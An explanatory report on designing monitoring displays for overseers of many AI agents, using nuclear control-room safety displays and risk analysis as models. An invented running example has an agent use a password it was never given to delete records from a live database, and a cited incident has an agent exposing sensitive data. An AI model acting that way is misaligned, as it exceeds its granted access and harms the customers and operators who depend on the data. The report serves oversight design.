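# Monitoring displays for people who oversee many AI agents at once

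## The overseer's task and what a display does for it

A monitoring display for AI agents is a screen that one person or a small team uses to follow many agents at work and decide when to step in. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps. It uses tools to run code, search files or send messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. The overseer is the person who watches the agents and can question, correct or stop them. A fleet is all the agents that one overseer or team is responsible for at a given time. Unless the fleet is very small, the overseer sees little of the work directly and learns about it mostly from the screen.

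### Agents, traces and fleets

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a language model placed inside a control loop, with an interface to the outside world, a way to track its state, and a set of permissions. The permissions matter to an overseer as much as the model does, because the same model may be harmless when it can only read documents and dangerous when it has the password to a payment system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary programs, which execute steps written beforehand. An agent works out its course of action while it runs, so an overseer has no script to compare its actions against.

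The overseer has the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls, messages and results. A short stretch of a trace might contain a command to open a file, the file's contents, a command to a database, a result showing that the command removed 4,200 rows, and a message to another agent.

One person ends up responsible for many agents because each can run for a while unattended. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. While one agent works, a person can start a second and then a third. Agents can also start other agents.

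The most detailed public count of a fleet comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's Reuters report on the post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and together they made more than a billion decisions that month.

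Figures per employee are smaller. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. At six to one, an employee with a 40-hour week has 240 agent-hours a week, which is six agents at once if they run only in office hours and fewer than two if they run around the clock. So the typical employee who directs agents in person still has a small fleet, while the people who watch a whole platform have the very large ones.

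The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. The figure is based on the rates customers pay and does not count agents. Anthropic's numbers are also a poor guide to the average firm because it sells the product it is measuring and has adopted it unusually heavily. There is less public evidence about use outside the company. Anthropic's economic researchers put the average Claude Code user at 20 hours a week with the tool, but did not say how many agents that person runs at once.

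### Three ways of overseeing

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agents and interrupt them, or review their work afterwards. Most organisations mix these methods, but each requires different things from a display.

Under approval, the agent sends an approval request and waits for a person to allow or refuse the action. The person needs to see the exact action, the system it will touch, whether anyone can undo it, and enough of the task to judge whether the action belongs there. A slow answer leaves the agent idle but does no damage. However, one person can't keep up with many agents. A billion decisions in August, spread over 30,000 agents and 744 hours, come to about 45 decisions per agent per hour, assuming that both counts cover the same platform and that a decision is roughly one action. A person who spends ten seconds on each request and never pauses can answer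 360 an hour, enough for eight agents. Well before that point, people tend to approve requests without properly checking them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic has given this job to an automated monitor, software (often an AI model) that reads agents' activity and scores or flags it. The monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Even at that low rate, it blocked some 21,000 actions across the whole platform in the month, or one every two minutes.

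Watching and interrupting lets the agents act without waiting. The overseer needs to see the present state of the whole fleet at a glance and have a control that stops the right agent. How quickly the overseer must act depends on the harm. There may be an hour to stop an agent that is overspending its budget, but an agent can delete a database in one step. If the overseer looks away for ten minutes, a single agent at the August rate takes seven or eight steps, and a hundred agents take 750. These step counts support Zhu and Cai's warning against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, since the button helps only if the overseer knows in time which agent to stop.

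Experienced Claude Code users seem to move in this direction on their own. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that they let the agent proceed without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often.

Reviewing afterwards requires the complete trace and the state in which the agent left the systems it touched. The review can usually wait hours or days. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can stop a repeat and catch a pattern that builds up slowly across many agents. Anthropic runs a second monitor for this purpose. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and rely on the software to select the right ones.

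All three depend on the overseer's limited attention. Foster treats the shift from giving commands to allocating attention as a defining change in how people oversee agents, and some evidence supports this. Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, makes the weaker claim that the 80% is a share of delays. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, read the original paper as showing that agents wait longer than they work, which fits TechRadar's version.

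The agents' own requests also don't help much in deciding which agent to attend to first. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared the agents to children, where one who wants a juice box opened calls out as urgently as one with a bleeding finger. If the requests don't provide a usable ranking, the display has to provide one.

### Detecting, diagnosing, intervening, checking

When something goes wrong, the overseer has to detect it, diagnose it, intervene, and check that the intervention worked. An invented case shows how different these steps are.

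Suppose an overseer has 100 agents working on the software of an online shop. One of them is assigned to free space on a test database. It finds a password for the live customer database in a shared configuration file and starts deleting old orders from that database.

Detecting means noticing that something is wrong, which is hard in this case because the agent is deleting records as assigned and every command succeeds. A screen that only counted errors would show no problem. The overseer needs to see that the deletions are happening on the live database, where no agent should delete anything.

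Diagnosis means finding out what state the system is in and why. The deletions might come from an outside attacker with a stolen password, from a colleague's planned clean-up, or from an agent working on the wrong database. Each cause calls for a different response. To tell them apart, the overseer has to trace the count of deletions to the agent, the agent to the password, and the password to the file.

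If eleven other agents have read the same file, changing the password is better than stopping the agent, because it shuts out all twelve instead of leaving eleven that could do the same thing tomorrow. The better remedy depends on the cause of the problem, and a display that offers only a stop button next to each agent nudges the overseer towards stopping the agent even when changing the password would work better.

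Finally, the overseer checks whether the count of deletions has fallen to zero, whether the agent left a script running that continues without it, and whether the restored orders match the backup. The overseer can't establish any of this from the agent's message that it has stopped. Zhu and Cai argue that verification in general must compare the observed state of the world with the objective, rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded.

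To get through these steps, the overseer needs what researchers who study pilots and plant operators call situation awareness. As the engineer Mica Endsley defined it, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. In the shop, the overseer perceives that orders are vanishing from the live database at 300 a minute. The overseer understands that an agent is working in the wrong place with a password it was never meant to have. The overseer also foresees that, if 6,000 old orders stand between the agent and the unpaid ones, there are twenty minutes left before real money is at stake.

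The levels match the steps fairly well. Detection draws on perception, diagnosis on understanding, and the choice and timing of an intervention on foresight. Checking returns to perception, with fresh readings. A person can reach one level without reaching the next. Someone who sees a number climbing without knowing why has perceived the problem but is still far from fixing it. If the display shows only the number, the overseer has to search through traces to work out the rest.

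### Why a full log is not a display

A rough estimate shows that a screen displaying every trace live would be far from workable, even though everything in the shop example would be somewhere in those traces.

If each decision leaves two lines in the trace, one for the action and one for the result, a hundred agents making 45 decisions an hour each produce about 9,000 lines an hour. A person who reads 250 words a minute without a break would read 15,000 words in that time. The remaining unknown is the length of a line, which ranges from a one-word reply to a whole file.

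| Average words per line | Lines one person reads in an hour | Share of the fleet's 9,000 lines | Agents one person can follow in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 500 | 5.6% | 5 or 6 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.7% | 1 or 2 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.6% | less than 1 |

The assumptions are crude, and the decision rate comes from one company's engineering work. Even if the estimate understates how much of the fleet a reader can cover by a factor of three, most of it would still go unread. The estimate also generously assumes that people read database output as fast as ordinary prose.

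Wilmers and colleagues found something similar at Anthropic. They calculated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at the same 250 words a minute and with 0.75 words per token (a token is the fragment of text that a model handles as a unit). Hochstein lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The calculation is based on the tokens that agents output, so reading what their tools returned would presumably take additional time.

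Even an overseer who could read every line would find the log hard to use, because it lists events in order of time and the overseer needs to know what state things are in. In the shop, the line that records a deletion on the live database looks almost the same as a thousand legitimate lines about the test database. To learn that twelve agents have read the same file, the overseer has to combine twelve traces. Logs also don't record what failed to happen, so if last night's backup never ran, the traces may show no sign of it, even though recovering the orders depends on that backup.

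Automated monitors can read all 9,000 lines, and at Anthropic they read far more than that, but somebody still has to decide what the monitors should look for and what they should show a person. The overseer still uses the trace for diagnosis, once something else has shown where to look.

### What a display shows instead, and where the knowledge comes from

Designers of displays for dangerous processes start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards. A critical function is something people must keep true to prevent serious harm, whatever the cause of the trouble. For the shop, one critical function is keeping customer records intact. A critical variable is a measured quantity that shows whether a critical function is holding, such as the number of live records deleted per minute outside any approved job. An abnormal condition exists when a limit that protects against harm has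 been crossed or is about to be. Here the limit might be zero, so the first unapproved deletion would cross it. An alarm is a signal that interrupts the overseer because a timely response is needed.

This approach suits the overseer's position because the designer of the shop's display did not have to predict that an agent would find a password in a configuration file. An attacker, a careless colleague or a faulty script would have changed the same variable.

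Most knowledge about building such displays comes from control rooms, especially those of nuclear power stations. Their operators have long had a job much like overseeing many AI agents. A few people are responsible for a process they cannot see directly, they monitor it through more instruments than they can read, and serious events are so rare that most crews encounter them only in a simulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators required every nuclear control room to have a concise display of critical plant variables. Engineers had to argue in detail about which variables to include, and researchers could test crews using the displays and see where they made mistakes.

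Hochstein traces the research field of cognitive systems engineering to the spread of computer-based automation through safety-critical work in the early 1980s. He describes its central idea as being that new automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it. Anthropic's employees appear to be rediscovering this. Wilmers and colleagues describe a shift to "meta-work", in which staff build tools to see what their agents are doing and monitor the pipelines in which the agents run. The infrastructure group does the most meta-work, at an estimated 29% of its working time.

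## The short list of critical variables in nuclear control rooms

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a set of pumps stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Within three hours, a fault that should have been minor had severely damaged the reactor's core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the escaped radiation would have a negligible effect on physical health, but estimated the financial cost at one to two billion dollars or more. The operators had hundreds of alarms and instruments in front of them, and they misread the plant's condition for over two hours.

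### Three Mile Island as a display failure

In this type of reactor, pumps circulate water, called the coolant, between the core, where it picks up heat, and the steam generators, where it gives up that heat. High pressure keeps the coolant from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with water below and steam above, regulates the pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too high.

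The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the loop, the coolant warmed and expanded until its pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi) and the relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing about 6% as much heat. The valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, but it stuck open and let coolant out for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the coolant system's capacity.

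The control panel had a light for this valve, added after it had stuck open a year earlier. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The water level in the pressurizer misled the operators more seriously. They used it to judge how much water the whole system held, which works as long as the only steam is at the top of the pressurizer. The level climbed at first because pumps were adding water faster than the valve released it, and then because the coolant heated up and expanded. About five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the reading rose while the system emptied.

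The operators had been trained to fear a completely full system, in which pressure is hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps had started automatically and were delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made him believe the system would soon be full. The crew then began draining coolant, which also made sense given the reading they trusted.

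Other instruments contradicted that reading. The temperature in the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. But the pipe had often run close to 200°F because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the rest to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting in the sump of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam along with water. These signs appeared on different instruments or on none, and the crew explained each one separately or not at all.

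The most useful quantity was missing from the panel, although both of its ingredients were there. Water boils at a temperature that depends on its pressure, about 650°F at 2,200 psi and about 545°F at 1,000 psi. Coolant at 580°F is therefore 70 degrees short of boiling at the higher pressure and well past it at the lower. Engineers call this distance the subcooling margin:

subcooling margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − present coolant temperature

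The panel displayed pressure and temperature, but the President's Commission noted that it did not directly show that the combination meant the coolant was turning to steam. To find out, an operator would have had to read two instruments and look up a third number, in a room where more than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes.

Four members of the regulator's staff later wrote in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989) that the available displays were widely dispersed and gave information about single components, which made it hard to compare variables or put symptoms together. They also blamed this arrangement for the way operators in the accident fixated on a few variables and investigated irrelevant anomalies while the core was in danger.

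At 6:22, someone finally shut a backup valve below the stuck one. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water.

A better display might not have been enough. Besides the control room, the inquiry listed poor training, confusing procedures and unheeded warnings as causes. Thirteen months before the accident, after operators elsewhere had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling in a similar incident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had urged clear new instructions, but none followed. A crew with the same fear of a full system might also have explained away a shrinking subcooling margin. Still, the commissioners all agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room could have made the accident significantly easier to manage.

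### Five functions and their variables

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included a safety parameter display among its reforms after the accident. On 17 December 1982 it sent every licensee *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982), a condensed set of requirements that replaced the earlier, longer ones. The text, reprinted in full in the NRC's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), calls for "a concise display of critical plant variables", which should help operators determine quickly and reliably whether the plant is safe and whether they need to act to protect the core. The display must be continuous, convenient to reach and easy to understand.

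The NRC compared the display to the basic instruments that show a pilot the attitude and performance of an aircraft. The display supplemented the ordinary panels, and the NRC exempted it from the earthquake and backup standards for safety equipment. In return, operators had to train for accidents both with and without it. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes the display's purpose as aiding detection. Diagnosis was secondary, and the NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), the chapter of its review plan on these displays, excluded help with diagnosis from the staff's review.

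At a minimum, the display had to cover five functions. The NRC let each plant choose its own variables, but Lapinsky and colleagues published sample sets that NRC staff had accepted, one for pressurised-water reactors (the type at Three Mile Island) and one for boiling-water reactors, in which the coolant boils by design.

| Function | What must stay true | Typical variables, pressurised-water reactor | Typical variables, boiling-water reactor |
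| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactivity control | The chain reaction stays at the intended level, or stops | Neutron readings in three ranges, from shutdown to full power | Neutron readings in two ranges |
| Core cooling and heat removal | Water covers the fuel and carries its heat away | Coolant level, subcooling margin, temperatures at the core exit and in the pipes leaving and entering the reactor, steam-generator pressure, flow in the shutdown cooling system | Water level in the reactor vessel, temperature in the drywell (the chamber around the vessel) |
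| Coolant-system integrity | The vessel and pipes neither leak nor crack | Coolant pressure, temperature of the returning coolant, water level in the containment sump, steam-generator pressure, level and radiation | Pressure in the reactor vessel |
| Radioactivity control | Radioactive material stays inside the plant | Radiation in the exhaust stacks, steam lines and containment | Radiation in the exhaust stacks, waste gas and containment |
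| Containment conditions | The building around the reactor stays sealed and whole | Pressure, hydrogen, whether the valves that seal the building have closed | Drywell pressure and temperature, temperature and level of the pool that absorbs escaping steam, hydrogen, oxygen, whether the sealing valves have closed |

If all the stack monitors count as one, the list has about 20 different quantities for the first type and 14 for the second, out of the hundreds of readings in a control room. Some quantities serve two functions.

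The staff's reasons for including or rejecting a variable are more useful to a designer in another field than the variables themselves. To monitor reactivity, the staff wanted neutron readings, which measure the chain reaction directly, rather than control rod positions, because a partly inserted rod leaves the power level unknown. They considered such indirect signs inconclusive and possibly misleading, and the relief-valve light is an example.

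No single instrument shows whether the core of a pressurised-water reactor is being cooled, so the staff accepted a group of readings that together support a strong inference. A boiling-water reactor needs fewer readings. According to the manufacturer's analyses, fuel damage is unlikely while water covers two-thirds of the core, so the water level largely indicates whether cooling is adequate. The emergency procedures already based the operators' actions on that level. The staff decided that a reading of the total flow of water through the core was useful but unnecessary.

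They also dropped readings that another reading already implied or that nobody would act on. In the more likely accidents at a pressurised-water reactor, steam fills the containment and the pressure there determines the temperature, so showing the temperature as well would add nothing. In rarer accidents, the temperature can differ from what the pressure implies, but only until water sprays start, and the general emergency guidelines included no action based on the difference.

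### Why watch functions instead of named accidents

The alternative was to list the accidents that might happen and give operators the signs of each. Nuclear engineers had worked roughly that way before 1979. The President's Commission found that regulators and industry had concentrated on the worst equipment failures they could imagine, especially the break of a huge coolant pipe, and had assumed that a plant that could survive those could handle anything smaller. Large breaks happen so fast that machines must handle them. The failures at Three Mile Island were minor and developed slowly, so the outcome depended on the operators, whom the designers had done little to support.

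Small failures also combine in too many ways to list. Fifty components that can each fail in one way give 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 groups of three, and a power station has far more than fifty components. The operator would also have to recognise which accident was under way before knowing which signs to look for. The crew at Three Mile Island believed the system had too much water, and that belief guided what they looked at.

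A list organised by functions avoids both problems. The sample set for pressurised-water reactors does not include the position of the relief valve, but a valve stuck open would show up in it as falling coolant pressure, a shrinking subcooling margin, water in the sump and rising pressure in the containment. An unanticipated pipe crack would produce much the same pattern. In either case, the operators could start restoring the water before finding the leak. The emergency procedures that plants introduced in the same period followed this logic and required crews to keep checking and maintaining the critical functions throughout an emergency.

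The weak point is the list of functions, which covers unforeseen causes only if it includes every route to serious harm. Someone has to identify those routes in advance. Baltimore Gas and Electric, which ran the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, used seven functions where the NRC required five. According to the company's *Safety Parameter Display System Report for Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant* (1988), one of the additions covered the electricity, cooling water and compressed air that the plant's other systems depend on. The other came from splitting the containment function in two, one for conditions inside the containment and one for its seals.

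Licensees still tested the list partly against named accidents. Each had to submit a written analysis of why its variables were sufficient for "a wide range of events", including the symptoms of severe accidents. Calvert Cliffs also used its display for diagnosis. It showed steam-generator pressure so that operators could tell a coolant leak from a broken steam pipe, both of which lower the coolant pressure. The NRC's review plan separated diagnosis from detection more neatly than the plant did in practice.

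### One function, step by step

A critical-function status tree turns a group of readings into one colour-coded status for a function. It is a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, ordered from most to least serious, and the first "yes" sets the colour. An operator can work through it without any theory of what has gone wrong.

The function that failed first at Three Mile Island was the control of coolant pressure and inventory, meaning the amount of water in the system. Calvert Cliffs' display had five red alarms and two yellow ones for it. Baltimore Gas and Electric listed them without an order. Arranged as a tree, they look like this:

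| Step | Question | If yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is the water level in the reactor vessel low? | Red |
| 2 | Has the emergency cooling system failed? | Red |
| 3 | Has the switch to recirculating water from the sump failed? | Red |
| 4 | Is the coolant pressure too high? | Red |
| 5 | Is the subcooling margin too high, so that the coolant is very cold for its pressure and the vessel may crack? | Red |
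| 6 | Is any pressurizer relief valve open? | Yellow |
| 7 | Is the pressurizer level abnormal? | Yellow |
| | None of these | Normal |

Suppose the crew at Three Mile Island had gone through these questions four minutes into the accident. The first four answers would be no, because the reactor vessel was still full, the emergency pumps were running, there was no need yet to recirculate water, and the pressure was low. The fifth would be no because the margin was shrinking. The sixth would be yes if the valve's indicator used a sensor on the valve itself, but with the light on the actual panel it would be no. The crew would then reach the last question, where the high pressurizer level would turn the function yellow even though the light was wrong.

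Yellow would have been correct, but an abnormally high level could still have encouraged the operators to cut the water. Calvert Cliffs had a better warning under the neighbouring function, heat removal: a yellow alarm for a low subcooling margin. That alarm would have come on by the time the coolant started to boil, five and a half minutes in. A high level with no subcooling margin points to steam in the reactor.

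After the operators cut the emergency pumps, the answer at step 2 would have depended on whether the software counted a deliberate reduction as a failure. With a reading of the water level in the vessel, step 1 would have turned red by 6:15 at the latest, when the water was below the top of the core, whatever anyone believed about the valve. But Three Mile Island had no instrument for that level, so nobody could have answered step 1, and a tree gives no protection when it depends on quantities nobody measures.

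Calvert Cliffs also shows how a display can contain a lot of data and stay concise. Its pages held about a hundred entries, some repeated, several times as many as the NRC's sample set. But every page had a row of seven alarm windows, one for each function, so an operator studying the reactivity page would still see the heat-removal window change. The display also saved operators some arithmetic. An industry guideline called for the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor so that operators could subtract the temperature of the coolant returning to it, and Calvert Cliffs displayed the difference directly.

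### What 57 units installed

Lapinsky and colleagues reviewed the displays at 57 reactor units, and 37 were concise enough to satisfy the NRC. Most of these used one screen, or two side by side, and some left a few variables on conventional instruments nearby. The reviewers accepted this mixture only where the user could take in everything without moving. An on-off light could be too far away to read if its position or pattern made its meaning clear. A display failed if the user had to turn away from it to assess a critical function, because that would recreate the scattered panels of 1979.

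A much bigger problem was that only 21 of the 57 units displayed the state of the plant's safety continuously. At the other 36, an operator could typically call up the information from the computer. The reviewers did not count this, because they explicitly distinguished a continuous display from information that is "continuously available for display".

The distinction matters because operators need a reason to call up a page. Operators who misunderstand the plant's condition need the page most but have the least reason to open it. The crew at Three Mile Island was unlikely to have called up a page about loss of coolant while they believed there was too much coolant.

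Plants could satisfy the rule with a screen reserved for the critical variables, or with several pages plus a cue that was always visible and changed whenever a function was in trouble. The cue is more practical for any system with too many variables for one screen, because only the status of each function needs permanent space and operators can open the supporting detail with a keystroke. The display's location also matters. Seventeen units had put theirs in an inconvenient place, and one had hung the screen from the ceiling, too high for anyone in the control room to read.

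Eleven units had displays that were too slow. The reviewers wanted the screen to respond to a request in about two to three seconds, and in no more than about ten, which would let an operator get a current overview of the plant within ten seconds. The worst systems took from about 30 seconds to several minutes, and the delay varied so much that operators couldn't tell whether the computer was working on a command, had failed to register it or had crashed. Some operators retyped the command, which could lock the keyboard for minutes or hours.

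Several of the slow systems updated the screen only when somebody requested a new snapshot. To see a trend, the operator had to request repeated snapshots and compare them from memory, and could mistake an old screen for a current one. A screen that refreshes often can also show old data. If the computer refreshes a number every few seconds but reads the sensor once a minute, the number looks steady while the real quantity rises or falls. At some plants, someone could change how often the computer read a sensor without the operators knowing, and the operators generally assumed that every refresh brought new data. How often a sensor should be read depends on the variable. The reviewers wanted coolant pressure to be current to within a few seconds, while for some radiation levels, readings a minute or more apart were enough.

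Trend graphs also need a fine enough scale. One plant's graph of reactor pressure moved in steps of 125 psi. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was supposed to open and close at pressures about 50 psi apart, so both pressures could have fallen within a single step.

The reviewers rejected the choice of information at 17 units. A few displayed too much, either crowded onto one screen or spread over so many pages that operators got lost, but omissions were more common. In a separate count, based only on whether the variables covered the five functions, the same report lists 25 units as sufficient and 29 as inadequate. Lapinsky and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures or account for the remaining three units. On either count, a sizeable share of plants got the list wrong even though the NRC had named the functions.

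The missing variables mostly concerned heat removal, radioactivity and containment. They included radiation readings, hydrogen and oxygen in the containment, flow in the shutdown cooling system, and whether valves had sealed the containment. Several of these matter little during normal operation at full power, which may be why designers overlooked them, but operators need them in an emergency.

The NRC's own policy also limited the lists. To get displays installed quickly, the agency let licensees define the contents and did not insist on variables that would need new sensors. Its sample list for boiling-water reactors omits neutron readings in the middle range, partly because 61% of reactor sites had not connected them to their computers and only two or three had programmed the computer to make real use of them. The reviewers judged the readings desirable but not worth the programming effort.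 Even so, more than five years after the 1982 letter, NRC staff estimated that about three-quarters of plants still had no fully operational display, partly because many of the systems already in control rooms were too unreliable for operators to use.

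## Choosing the variables for AI agents by risk

A fleet of AI agents has no agreed equivalent of the five nuclear functions, so each company chooses for itself what to watch. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that engineering budgets currently drive the choice, when risk should. They want companies to watch an agent that runs compliance checks on loans more closely than one that summarises meeting notes. Designers can apply the same reasoning to the individual readings on an overseer's screen, in five steps:

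1. Name the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
2. Derive the functions that prevent those outcomes.
3. Find measurable signs that a function is failing.
4. Rank the signs by risk.
5. Cut the list to what fits on one screen.

### From unacceptable outcomes to measurable signs

In the online shop with 100 agents, the unacceptable outcomes might be permanently losing customer records, exposing customers' data, running up a ruinous bill, and having agents that nobody can stop. Tool errors don't belong on the list, because many are harmless.

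The designer turns an outcome into a function by asking what must stay true to prevent that outcome. To prevent the loss of customer records, one function is that agents delete live data only in approved jobs. A second is that a working backup exists, so the records survive a bad deletion. The sign for this second function is the time since someone last restored a backup successfully.

Paulsen (2005), in *Design of Process Displays based on Risk Analysis Techniques*, presents a systematic method for working out which signs to display from a plant's goals. The method draws on her eight years as a shift engineer at a research reactor. The designer splits the plant's main goal into sub-goals, then traces the causes of each sub-goal's failure down to something an instrument can show.

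Paulsen's main example is a plant that extracts uranium by pumping a slurry of ore through heated pipes. One sub-goal is to keep the pipes full of liquid, which fails if the slurry boils. The slurry boils when the pressure drops too low for the temperature, as it can when a pump fails or a pipe leaks. The display therefore needs to compare the pressure with the boiling pressure, which is nearly the comparison missing from the panel at Three Mile Island. Paulsen also analysed the plant with the Abstraction Hierarchy, an established method that describes a plant in levels from its purpose down to its physical parts, but found it hard to see where that comparison would fit.

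The evidence for her method is thin. Paulsen designed the plant's displays before she had the method, and they already showed most of what it called for. This suggests that the method leads to the same choices an experienced engineer would make, but not that operators catch more failures with it.

Her point about the main goal also applies to agents. In a power station, the pressure in the condenser, where steam turns back into water, is one of the most important readings for efficiency but unimportant for safe production. Similarly, an overseer whose goal is finished work needs to know which agents are stuck, while one whose goal is to prevent serious harm needs information about passwords and backups first. A designer who hasn't chosen between these goals has no good way to decide what to leave out.

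### Fault trees, event trees and importance measures

A fault tree starts from a harmful event and works back through its causes. It uses "and" to join causes that must occur together, and "or" to join causes that are each sufficient. For example, the shop permanently loses customer records if something destroys the live records *and* the backup can't restore them. Something destroys the live records if an agent tries to delete them *and* the database's permissions don't block the deletion, *or* if an approved job corrupts them.

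Suppose that in every 1,000 agent-hours, agents try to delete live records once, and approved jobs corrupt live records 0.02 times. The permissions fail to refuse one attempt in 500, and the backup fails one time in 20. The frequencies of permanent loss are then:

- through a forbidden deletion: 1 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001
- through an approved job: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

Together they come to 0.0011 per 1,000 agent-hours. For 100 agents running around the clock, that is about once a year.

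Risk analysts use importance measures to find out how much each part of a system matters to such a total. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if the part never failed. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the part had definitely failed:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (present risk − risk if the part never fails) ÷ present risk

risk achievement worth = risk if the part has failed ÷ present risk

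| Safeguard | Chance of failing when needed | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database permissions | 0.002 | 9% | 46 |
| Backup | 0.05 | 100% | 20 |

Perfect permissions would remove only 9% of the risk, because most of it comes from approved jobs, which the permissions let through, so an engineer would improve the backup instead. But if someone turns the permissions off for maintenance and forgets to turn them back on, the shop can expect to lose records about every eight days instead of once a year. A safeguard that rarely fails may therefore deserve a permanent place on the screen even if improving it would reduce the risk very little, because the overseer needs to know immediately if it stops working.

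An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting with a triggering event and branching each time a safeguard works or fails. In the shop, an agent reads a file containing the live password, then connects to the live database, then tries to delete something. The overseer may be able to see a sign at each branch. Early signs leave more time to act but are less conclusive, since many agents will hold a password they never misuse.

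Nuclear engineers have used this kind of analysis to choose what operators see. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.D*, a record of the control-room reforms after Three Mile Island, called for analysts to study accident sequences to identify the information that would show the plant's status unambiguously.

### What a variable on the screen is worth

Importance measures leave out whether the overseer can do anything about a failure after seeing it. The value of putting a variable *v* on the screen depends on that as well:

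value of *v* = sum over all failures of (frequency × cost × gain from *v*)

The gain is the chance that the overseer stops the failure in time with *v* on the screen, minus the chance without it. A variable that nobody would act on has a gain of zero, even if it reveals a serious failure.

The following numbers are invented. Frequencies are per 1,000 agent-hours, and the unit of cost is one runaway bill.

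| What the variable reveals | Frequency | Cost | Gain | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access outside scope | 0.02 | 100 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Runaway spending | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stuck agents | 20 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

A fleet of 100 agents completes 1,000 agent-hours in ten hours. Its overseer would deal with two stuck agents an hour, a runaway bill every 20 hours, and access outside scope about once every three weeks if the agents run around the clock. Agents get stuck 1,000 times as often as they access something outside their scope, but the variable that reveals stuck agents is worth less than a third as much as the one that reveals access outside scope. A designer who only asked overseers what they deal with most would probably rank the variables in the wrong order.

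The ranking is fairly sensitive to the gain. If the gain fell from 0.6 to below 0.2, access outside scope would rank below runaway spending. Slow review could easily lower the gain that much. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a typical AI developer's safeguards from public documents and estimated that a person reviews a flagged interaction after about 30 minutes. With that delay, the overseer would see a one-step deletion too late to prevent it. The same reading can be valuable when harm builds up over time. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

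Variables also overlap, so you can't just add their values. Suppose that showing credentials held (the passwords and permissions that agents have) would by itself give a gain of 0.5 against access outside scope. Its value would be 0.02 × 100 × 0.5 = 1.0, which would put it second. But if the screen already shows access outside scope, adding credentials might raise the total gain only from 0.6 to 0.7, which would add a value of 0.02 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.2.

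It may still be worth including because it helps with a different failure. Suppose a password shared by several agents leaks to an outsider 0.005 times per 1,000 agent-hours, each leak causes a loss of 100, and the reading gives a gain of 0.5 for this failure. That adds 0.25, for a total of 0.45, slightly above runaway spending. The designer should therefore pick the most valuable variable, recalculate the others as if it were already on the screen, and repeat until the screen is full.

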